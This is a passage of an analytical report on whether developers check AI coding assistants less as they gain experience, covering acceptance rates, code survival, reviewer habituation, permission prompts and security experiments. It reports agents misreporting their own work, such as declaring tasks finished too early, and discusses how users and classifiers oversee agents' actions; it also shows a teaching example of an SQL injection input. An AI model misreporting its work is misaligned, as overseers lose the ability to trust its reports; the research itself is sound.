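The kind of work also affects the rate. In GitHub's 2022 data, users accepted more suggestions in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript. American users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during working hours, but Ziegler and colleagues found that the time itself mattered very little. People who did more of their coding at weekends had higher acceptance rates in general, perhaps because their projects were easier for Copilot. Developers who normally worked on weekdays accepted slightly fewer suggestions when they worked at a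 weekend, so the higher weekend rate probably doesn't show that people check less when they are relaxed.

A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. Copilot's software identified about 13,000 moments per user when a suggestion might have been appropriate, but showed one at only about a seventh of them. Suppose a tool has 100 possible suggestions. It assigns high confidence to 40, of which the developer would accept 24, and low confidence to the other 60, of which the developer would accept six. If it shows all 100, its acceptance rate is 30%. If it shows only the 40, the rate doubles to 60%, although the developer accepts 24 suggestions instead of 30. Fewer interruptions may well be worth the loss, but the higher rate doesn't mean the model has improved.

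### Using the rate as a target

The acceptance rate becomes even less informative when a company tries to raise it. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a tool that cuts each suggestion in half and offers the halves one after the other. Suppose a developer would accept three of ten whole suggestions. With the halves, they accept six pieces and reject the first half of each of the other seven suggestions, so they never see the second halves. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 46% (6 out of 13), but the code in the file is the same. Ziegler and colleagues therefore advise against using acceptance as the only measure of quality. The same caution applies when a company trains its model on accepted suggestions, as Cursor does.

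Problems can also appear long after acceptance. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of projects that adopted Cursor, in which development sped up for about two months and then returned to its earlier pace. The code also became more complex and produced more warnings from automated checks, and these problems persisted.

### What agents changed

With line completion, a developer decides whether to accept each suggestion. An agent can edit several files under a standing permission, so hundreds of lines can enter a project without any such decision. The developer may approve a plan, a command or a whole pull request, but the share of commands they approve is weak evidence of what they think of the code.

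The amount of code merged into a project is also a poor measure of that code's value. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job.

Discarded code may still have been useful. *Agentic Much* notes that agents make it easy to try several solutions before choosing one. If a developer asks for three versions of a sign-up page and keeps the best, about a third of the agent's code survives, but the other two versions helped the developer choose.

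### Survival into commits

The SWE-chat dataset has the most detailed public data on what happens to agents' code. Its September 2026 version contains 229,000 prompts from almost 18,000 sessions in more than 700 public projects. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves each session and links it to the resulting commit.

Baumann and colleagues traced an agent's code by replaying its edits in order, labelling each line as old or agent-written, and comparing the result with the committed files. They limited this analysis to the 48% of sessions they could match clearly to commits.

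The researchers calculated survival in two ways. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, replaces ten of them itself, and the developer commits 60 of the remaining 90. Survival is 60% of everything the agent wrote, or 67% of the code left after its own edits.

| Who wrote the committed code | Survival of all agent-written lines | Survival without lines the agent replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote nearly all of it (at least 99%) | 65.0% | 69.9% |
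| Developer and agent both contributed | 55.9% | 62.6% |
| Overall | 59.4% | 65.4% |

Developers deleted about 30% of the agents' lines before committing, and the agents themselves replaced most of the other lost lines. Baumann and colleagues note that an agent typically replaces its own code because the user has objected to it. The higher figures in the last column therefore leave out much of the code that users disliked.

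Code survival was highest in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, which made up 41% of the dataset. The paper notes that this may be because the code better matched what users wanted or because users examined it less. Commits from these sessions also introduced more security vulnerabilities per line, so better code is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Overall survival rose from 44.3% in the dataset's first release, in April 2026, to 59.4% five months later. The dataset also changed over that period. It more than tripled in size, the number of projects rose from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. Better agents, different developers and lighter checking could all have contributed to the increase.

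The sample is also unusual because it includes only developers who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. If a developer abandons an agent's work completely, the session never enters the dataset, so the actual survival rate is probably lower. If abandoned sessions contained a fifth of all agent-written code, the overall survival rate would be about 48%.

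Some deleted code might also have survived in another form, for example if the developer rewrote it in a different file. This seems uncommon. In 92 of the 100 deletions the researchers examined, they found no trace of the code in the commit.

### Pushback

Pushback is a more direct sign that developers are paying attention. It includes corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users pushed back or interrupted the agent on 50.2% of prompts. Most of this was pushback, since users interrupted on only 4.5% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

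The pushback rate was about the same whether or not the agent wrote nearly all the code, so developers who leave the writing to an agent are not accepting everything it does. But they may be checking the program's behaviour more than its code. A developer who sees the login page crash will complain without having read the code, and will see no problem if the page works for every address they try.

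The figure of one half is approximate because a language model classified the prompts. On a sample of 100, its decisions about whether a prompt was pushback matched the human labels 79% of the time.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used developers' objections to find breakdowns between developers and agents in 20,574 sessions, some of them from SWE-chat. In about 23% of the 16,118 breakdowns, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by declaring a task finished too early. The method counts a false report only if the developer objected to it, and it misses cases where developers silently rejected the agent's work or corrected the code themselves. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns became less common over time, which could mean that agents improved or that developers noticed fewer of the agents' mistakes.

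An alternative is to measure how much of a task an agent completes and how much help it needs. For *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), the researchers built simulated users from recorded sessions and had new agents attempt the same work. They multiplied the share of goals an agent met by

(*n*_real + 1) / (*n*_sim + 1)

where *n*_real is the number of follow-up messages the real user sent and *n*_sim is the number the simulated user sent. An agent that meets 80% of the goals after three follow-ups, when the real user needed seven, scores 0.8 × 8/4, or 1.6. If it needs seven too, it scores 0.8.

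This score gives no credit for code that an inattentive user left in place. But a language model derives the goals from the recorded session, so they may omit a problem that never came up there. If nobody in the original session thought about capital letters in the database, an agent could get full marks for a fix that locks Ana out. Reading replays of their own sessions with three agents led 14 of 16 users to change how they ranked the agents.

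### Survival after the merge

Researchers can also follow code after it joins the main version of a project. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked about 649,000 lines from merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects for at least five months. Agent-written lines were modified at 83% of the rate of human-written lines in the same projects when every pull request counted equally, but there was no statistically significant difference when every line counted equally.

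Their paper includes an example of why the weighting matters. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The share of code modified is 91% when measured by lines (10,000 of 10,990) but 1% when each pull request counts equally.

The same researchers then tried 88 combinations of measurement choices in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent designed to work more autonomously, the result depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code when the researchers treated every line as independent. Only three did when they accounted for lines in the same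 project often changing together.

Even a reliable figure for how much code survives after the merge would be a poor measure of errors. Developers often change good code to add a feature, and only about 36% of the commits that changed agents' code in the first study were bug fixes. The faulty login fix could also stay unchanged for months if Ana gives up without complaining.

### Feeling faster

GitHub originally argued for the acceptance rate on the grounds that it tracked how productive developers felt. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), a randomised trial at METR, found that this feeling can be badly wrong. Its 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly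 used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Beforehand, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. At these rates, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but developers believed it took 80.

These developers don't appear to have been complacent about the code. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's outputs, 75% reported reading every line of AI-generated code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work. They still greatly overestimated how much time the assistant saved them.

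The trial was small, and the developers in it knew their projects so well that an assistant had unusually little to add. METR (2025) considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" more robust than the slowdown.

A follow-up using newer tools began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), tasks took the original developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, as the ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

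METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. The study therefore missed much of the work where AI might have helped most. Time also became harder to measure because some developers did other work while an agent ran. METR considers the data too unreliable to establish how much AI now helps, and is redesigning the study.

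Other recent estimates are much higher but rely on weaker methods. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts would have taken without AI. For seven of its technical staff, the estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long, which METR treats as a rough upper limit on the real gain. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

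## Whether developers check less as they gain experience

The loop hypothesis starts from the premises that developers trust an assistant more after it has worked well for them, and that they check its work less as their trust grows. A proper test would follow the same developers for months. The closest available records, from GitHub and Anthropic's logs, show only what people did, so evidence about what they believed has to come from surveys.

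### Reviewers of agents' pull requests

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed coding agents' pull requests on GitHub during the first seven months of 2025. Each person reviewed at least ten, and the median was 17. The 11,429 reviews came from fairly popular open-source projects, and nearly all were of code from Copilot, Devin, Codex or Cursor.

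The researchers sorted each person's reviews by date and split them at the midpoint. The share of reviews that approved the pull request rose from 30.1% in the earlier period to 36.8% in the later one. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

An approval rate of 30% doesn't mean that reviewers rejected everything else. GitHub also lets a reviewer comment without giving a verdict, and most reviews ended that way. When Yu and colleagues grouped the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience, the change looked larger:

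| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comments fell by 22%. These figures are less reliable than the comparison of the two periods, because the paper doesn't make clear how the reviews were divided into tenths. If the researchers pooled everyone's reviews and divided them by review number, the latest tenth came only from people who had reviewed dozens of pull requests, and those people may have been more approving from the start. Splitting each person's history into tenths would avoid this problem.

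Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved human code more often than agents' code (37.8% against 30.7%). By June, the approval rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' code. If reviewers had become more lenient overall, they should have approved more human code too.

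A change in who did which work could also produce this pattern. If the developers on a project start giving routine fixes to an agent and keep the difficult ones for themselves, agents' pull requests become easier to approve and human ones harder, even if no reviewer changes their standards. The typical size of agents' pull requests stayed the same, which counts slightly against this explanation, but size is a poor guide to difficulty (the faulty login fix is one line long).

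The rise was clear for Copilot (9.1 percentage points), but the estimates for Devin, Codex and Cursor were all compatible with no change.

### Three explanations for the rise

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, and sensibly approved more of it. They may have had a growing backlog, so pull requests waited longer before somebody approved them. Or they may have stopped looking closely after many reviews without trouble, which Yu and colleagues call reflexive habituation. Parasuraman and Manzey's term "learned carelessness" fits this last explanation better, since it depends on good outcomes and not just repetition.

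The median wait for a review after a pull request was opened rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which is consistent with a growing backlog. Yu and colleagues suspect that pull requests spent longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time reading them, but they had no measure of reading time.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation over well-founded trust as the explanation because reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would have approved more but kept inspecting the code as thoroughly as before.

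Careful reviewers write fewer comments when there is less to criticise, so this argument can't rely on comments alone as a measure of inspection. If approving reviews average 0.2 comments and other reviews average 1.3, a rise in the approval rate from 27.9% to 42.4% would lower the overall average from 0.99 comments to 0.83. That 16% drop would occur even if everybody read as carefully as before. Better code could therefore explain both the rise in approvals and much of the decline in comments.

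All four main agents were updated during 2025, so their code may well have improved. To separate the effects of experience and time, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each reviewer's history. Approval increased with experience for 65% of reviewers, but with date for only 46%. However, a reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two effects reliably.

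Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their study's most important gap is that it did not directly measure code quality. Under the checking rule, reviewers should check less if defects become rare enough. Researchers could settle the question by having experts look for defects in a sample of early and late pull requests, to find out how many defective changes the reviewers approved and whether defects were still common enough to justify a close look.

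The study shows that many reviewers treated agents' code differently after a few months. It is only weak evidence that they had become complacent, and even in the latest tenth of reviews, fewer than half were approvals. It also covers agents from early 2025, which were much less capable than current ones.

### From approving steps to monitoring

Developers who direct an agent can check its work while it runs, and Claude Code's logs contain some evidence of how this changes with experience. When Anthropic collected the logs, the agent asked permission for each action by default, but users could let it run a whole session without asking. New users did this in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*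 reports that users reached the higher rate at roughly 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may not be checking less. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve every step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention. But it doesn't show that they supervise the agent as much as before, because new users can also stop the agent by refusing permission. If a new user sees three permission prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them, the rate Anthropic later reported, about 9% of turns would contain a refusal. Combined with the 5% interruption rate, this means the new user would stop the agent in about 13% of turns, compared with 9%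 for an experienced user who interrupts but sees no prompts. To test this, researchers would need interruption rates for sessions with and without prompts, and data on how often the agent should have been stopped.

The rise in auto-approval also has explanations other than growing trust. Anthropic points out that the tool asked for approval every time by default, so some users may just have been adjusting it to their preferences as they got to know it. Heavy users may also differ from other users in having wanted an autonomous agent from the beginning. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

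Users also had better models in their later sessions. Ververs and colleagues report that coding agents became markedly more reliable in November 2025. A user who turned off the prompts in December may have been responding sensibly to that improvement.

Monitoring works well for some mistakes and badly for others. If the agent starts rewriting `check_password` when the fault is in the address lookup, a developer who is watching can stop it and lose only a few minutes. But a command that rewrites every address in the database may finish before the developer has read it.

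In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

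The survey also asked about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files or using the internet. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of these types without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer who reads every line of the login fix may still approve, without close review, the commands the agent runs while writing it.

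Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. This doesn't fit well with the idea that experienced developers replace one kind of check with another, but Wu and colleagues didn't test that idea directly and list it as a question for future research. Their survey relies on self-reports from a single point in time. It also doesn't distinguish careless approvals from sensible ones, and many actions are too harmless to need close review.

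### Permission prompts

By August 2026, Anthropic was arguing that permission prompts protect users poorly. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it announced that an automated classifier, instead of the user, would review the agent's actions in most new sessions. It reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them.

The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness. If 98 of every 100 commands are harmless, a user who reads and judges each one correctly will approve 98%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the rate is high enough to suggest that many users approve them by reflex.

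Users reject plans at a high rate, so they don't approve everything put in front of them. This doesn't necessarily mean they read plans more carefully than prompts, because plans give them more to disagree with. For example, a developer may reject a safe plan for the login fix because it leaves out the sign-up page. Reading a plan is also a better use of time than reading a prompt, since one correction can change everything the agent does afterwards.

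Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands that can run programs and change files. Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, while another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

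Allow-rules make the 97% figure harder to dismiss. A user who has a rule for routine commands no longer sees prompts for them, so the remaining prompts should be riskier on average and warrant more refusals. Still, finding out whether users notice dangerous commands would require a test that shows them some.

### The dangerous-command experiment

Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

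Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic's figures for the overlap make it possible to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the tester's judgement to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would still have got past both.

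Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation.

Anthropic has an interest in these results, and it designed the comparison. Its post announced a new default that lets its agent work longer without stopping, and advertised that users of the new mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The post reports how many dangerous commands the classifier blocked, but not how many harmless ones it blocked in the same sessions. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. Still, Anthropic would have to be very wrong for the conclusion to change, because real developers who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers would still miss most of them.

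Real developers might well be more careful, because the testers didn't own the code and would have lost nothing if a command had deleted a database. Under the checking rule, it was reasonable for them to skip the prompt, since reading it could prevent almost no loss to them. On the other hand, people often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them, and the dangerous commands in the test were meant to be obvious, while a developer at work may see one that looks routine.

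The decline within a session could also come from differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so different people saw it early and late. Suppose half of the testers read carefully and catch 30% of dangerous commands, and the other half click quickly and catch 5%. Early in a session, the average is about 17%. If the careful testers are too slow to reach 50 prompts, only the quick ones remain, and the average falls to 5% although nobody's attention has changed. Randomizing the command's position prevents this only if everyone assigned a late position gets that far. Anthropic reports neither how it chose the position nor how many testers were in each group.

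Even if the decline is real, it happened within one session. Tired testers might be as alert as before the next morning, so the experiment can't show what happens to a developer over months. It also doesn't show that trust caused the decline, since habituation can happen without trust.

Anthropic's records of real work are consistent with the experiment. Of the sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people with riskier projects may have preferred to approve actions themselves. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

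### What developers say about trust

Until 2025, developers' trust in AI tools fell as the tools spread, according to Stack Overflow's annual surveys. This is the opposite of what one might expect if good experiences raise trust. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Between 2024 and 2025, the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, according to Tech.co's *Survey*, and distrust rose from 31% to 46%, according to ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*.

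The newest edition, published in October 2026, makes this trend harder to interpret. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked people how much they trusted AI output as part of their work, and 14,304 answered:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
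| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or no use of AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a rise from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 2025 survey asked whether people trusted the tools' accuracy and offered different answers. Somebody who distrusted AI output in 2025 could easily have chosen "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026. That answer describes a developer who intends to check, and it hardly counts as trust in Lee and See's sense, which involves depending on something when the outcome is uncertain.

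Attitudes towards AI tools stopped getting worse in 2026. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), the share of respondents with a favourable view fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, then rose slightly to 62% in 2026. It was 71% among daily users. The samples may not represent developers in general, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, as the statistics site Our World in Data points out.

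The results are clearer within single surveys, where people who use AI more also trust it more. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Ververs and colleagues asked their 242 respondents whether they agreed with the statement "For many tasks, I trust my AI tools more than I trust myself." Among users of coding agents, 36% agreed and 47% disagreed, and agreement rose with use.

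They also combined four questions into an index of trust, which correlated fairly strongly with use (0.58). Two of the questions were whether AI tools made people more productive and whether experience had made them willing to hand over more work. People who answer yes to those will use the tools more, so the index exaggerates the link between trust and use. The question about trusting the tools more than oneself is better evidence.

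Concern about becoming too dependent on the tools did not change with use. Most agent users (58%) had this concern, which means many people use agents heavily despite it.

### How use and distrust can rise together

Average trust can fall even if every individual's trust rises, because the group of users changes. Suppose 40 developers use an assistant in the first year and 30 of them trust it. By the second year, two more of them trust it, but 40 new people have started using it because their employers require it, and only eight of those trust it. The share of users who trust the assistant has fallen from 75% to 50%, although nobody has lost trust.

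Distrust among newcomers may explain part of the change in Stack Overflow's figures, but probably not all of it. If the trust figures describe only people who used the tools, then for every 100 developers, about 27 used the tools and trusted them in 2024, and 26 did in 2025. The number who used the tools but distrusted them rose from about 19 to 36. The number of users also rose by 17, so newcomers could account for the whole increase in distrust only if almost all of them distrusted the tools. Some existing users probably lost trust as well, perhaps after noticing more errors.

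The survey questions also measure different things. A developer could honestly answer that AI output is often inaccurate and that they trust it more than their own work on database queries, which they rarely write. The same developer might check the assistant's work carefully in familiar code and accept it in code they feel less able to judge.

The link between heavy use and trust also doesn't show that use came first. People who already trusted AI may have used it more, while disappointed users gave it up. Both would leave the heaviest users with the most trust, even if no one became more trusting. Ververs and colleagues questioned each person only once, so their data can't distinguish these possibilities from the first premise of the loop hypothesis.

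Developers' stated distrust also does not reliably predict whether they check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 39% of developers said they often got plausible but incorrect output from their agents, and 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

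## Whether AI assistance makes code less secure

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse a program, for example to read other customers' data. Code with a vulnerability usually gives ordinary users the right results and passes ordinary tests, so a developer is unlikely to find the flaw without looking for it. If developers check an assistant's code less carefully than they should, vulnerabilities are among the errors most likely to get through.

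### A flaw that passes its tests

Suppose the website where Ana shops lets customers type in a tracking code to see where a parcel is going. The assistant writes this line to search the database, using SQL, the standard language for database queries:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = '" + code + "'"
```

When Ana types `7F3K`, the database finds her order. A test that creates an order and looks it up passes. But a stranger can type `' OR '1'='1` instead, which turns the query into this:

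```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every order, along with every customer's address. This attack is called SQL injection, and it works because the program lets a user's text become part of a command. The usual remedy is to send the text separately, so that the database treats it only as data:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = ?", (code,))
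```

Both versions give Ana the same result and pass the same test. To tell them apart, a developer has to recognise the pattern in the code, try a hostile input, or run a scanner (a program that searches code for known kinds of flaw).

### The first experiments

The earliest experiments disagreed about whether assistants make code less secure. All of them used assistants built on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model.

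*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava et al., 2022) analysed five short security-related tasks, such as encrypting a message. Of the 47 participants, mostly students, 33 had an assistant and 14 did not. People with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks.

One task was to add a student's name and age to an SQL database. According to the paper's text, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. The assistant often built the query by joining pieces of text, as in the parcel example. But the paper's summary table lists 21% of the unassisted solutions as insecure, which would be three people instead of one. With three, the difference could easily be due to chance.

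Across all the tasks, after adjusting for people's backgrounds, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer. This result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

On every task, people with the assistant also rated the security of their answers higher, on average, than the unassisted group did. One of them received insecure message-signing code that also lacked a line it needed to run. This participant added the missing line, wrote tests, and submitted the code once the tests passed, without checking whether it was secure.

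People who wrote secure code with the assistant trusted it less than those who wrote insecure code. On a task about restricting access to files, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 for those whose solutions were insecure. This is consistent with trust reducing checking. But only about four people with the assistant solved that task securely. Everyone also gave their ratings afterwards, so some may have lost trust because they noticed the assistant's mistakes.

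Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which memory errors are common and often dangerous. Half of the students had an AI assistant, and their code contained critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the other half's. The researchers chose 10% as the largest acceptable increase, and note that there is no agreed standard.

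In the assisted students' code, 63% of the bugs were in parts the students had written and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. One student submitted a function that the assistant had completed. It passed the basic tests but had three weaknesses. In the most serious, a very long item name could overwrite other data in memory.

A third experiment found a possible benefit. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) asked 25 people, mostly graduate students, to solve one problem with Copilot and another without it. They scored each solution from 0 to 100 by the share of possible vulnerabilities it avoided. On the harder problem, the median score was 54 with Copilot and 42 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the easier one, the median was 82 either way. Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight scored higher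 with Copilot and nine scored higher without it.

Asare and colleagues suggest that people struggling with a hard problem may stop thinking about security, while the assistant's suggestions stay just as secure. That is plausible, but the sample is too small to establish it.

The results of these experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Perry and colleagues found mixed results on only one task. It was their only task in C, the language used in both of the other experiments. An assistant may be worse at choosing a safe encryption library than at handling memory. The samples were also so small that chance could explain much of the difference.

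In all three experiments, people judged the code by reading it, because scanners were not good enough. Asare and colleagues tried a leading scanner, CodeQL, and it missed every vulnerability in their test samples. Sandoval and colleagues needed 66 hours to audit 63 programs, about an hour each. Few developers could take that long over every small change, and many lack the knowledge to audit code well. Under the checking rule, skipping such an audit can be reasonable, so missing a vulnerability is not in itself evidence of complacency.

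### Later experiments with professionals

Two experiments published in 2026 tested professionals with newer models, and neither found that AI made their code less secure.

The larger study, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), recruited 159 developers through a freelancing platform and asked them to write part of a website in Python, including registration and login. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and the third used the paid version. The study asked everyone to pay attention to security.

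The researchers then scored the 138 solutions that worked, giving one point for each of five kinds of vulnerability the developer avoided. The average was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the experiment doesn't establish that Gemini helped, though there is no sign in the averages that it did harm.

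The results varied greatly by type of vulnerability. The table gives the share of working solutions that had each one:

| Vulnerability | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| One user's text can run as code in another user's browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Another website can send requests in a user's name | 96% | 93% | 96% |
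| Inadequate checks on what users type | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Gemini seems to have helped most with password storage and SQL injection, which are well-known problems. When the researchers asked about security practices, 19 participants mentioned preventing SQL injection, but only four mentioned preventing forged requests from other websites. Almost all participants, with or without AI, left the site open to such requests.

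Programming experience had a statistically significant effect. About five more years of it raised the odds of avoiding a vulnerability by 23%, according to the paper's regression table, although the text also gives 43%. Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini can't fully replace experience, and several experienced participants described correcting Gemini's output. But the analysis estimated a single effect of experience for all participants, including those without AI, so it can't show that experienced developers are better at catching an assistant's mistakes.

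Security experience, by contrast, brought no measurable benefit. Among people using paid Gemini, those without security experience averaged 2.68 points and those with it averaged 2.00. The groups were small, with 19 and 31 people, and the researchers counted even a single course as experience.

All three groups were overconfident. On average, participants rated the security of their solutions above 5 on a seven-point scale, although a typical solution had about three of the five vulnerabilities. The ratings were slightly higher with Gemini, but so were the actual scores.

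The experiment had some weaknesses. Participants worked remotely, so the researchers had to rely on their word about which tools they had used. The researchers excluded 30 people who reported using the wrong ones. The reminder about security may also have made everyone more careful than usual.

The other experiment concerned security APIs, which are ready-made functions for jobs such as encrypting a connection. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks. One was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. Each developer did one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without AI.

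Developers were much more likely to write working code with Copilot. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 succeeded with it and 10 of 22 without it. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For instance, none of the programs that used an encrypted connection checked that the server's certificate matched the address they were trying to reach, so an attacker with a certificate for a different address could intercept the connection.

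After each task, the developers rated how strongly they agreed that their solution was secure. They disagreed after only three of the 44 tasks done with Copilot and eight of the 44 done without it. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these ratings. Most developers failed to recognise insecure code even when they had written it themselves.

Every solution failed the overall test, so it could not have shown that Copilot made the code less secure. The counts of individual mistakes are more informative, and they were nearly the same with and without Copilot. For example, 19 of 22 unassisted solutions allowed outdated encryption protocols or did not specify a version, as did 18 of 22 solutions written with Copilot.

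### Whether developers ask for secure code

An assistant may write more secure code if the developer asks for it, but few developers in these studies asked. Mousavi and colleagues had told their 44 participants that security would be evaluated, yet only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. Five more used a phrase about secure connections copied from the task description.

One of the two asked Copilot to review the finished code, received advice about protecting stored credentials, and ended the task without acting on it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in Copilot's first answer still accepted any certificate, which would let an attacker impersonate the server, although it included a note to replace that part before real use. Copilot fixed the problem when the developer asked it to check again.

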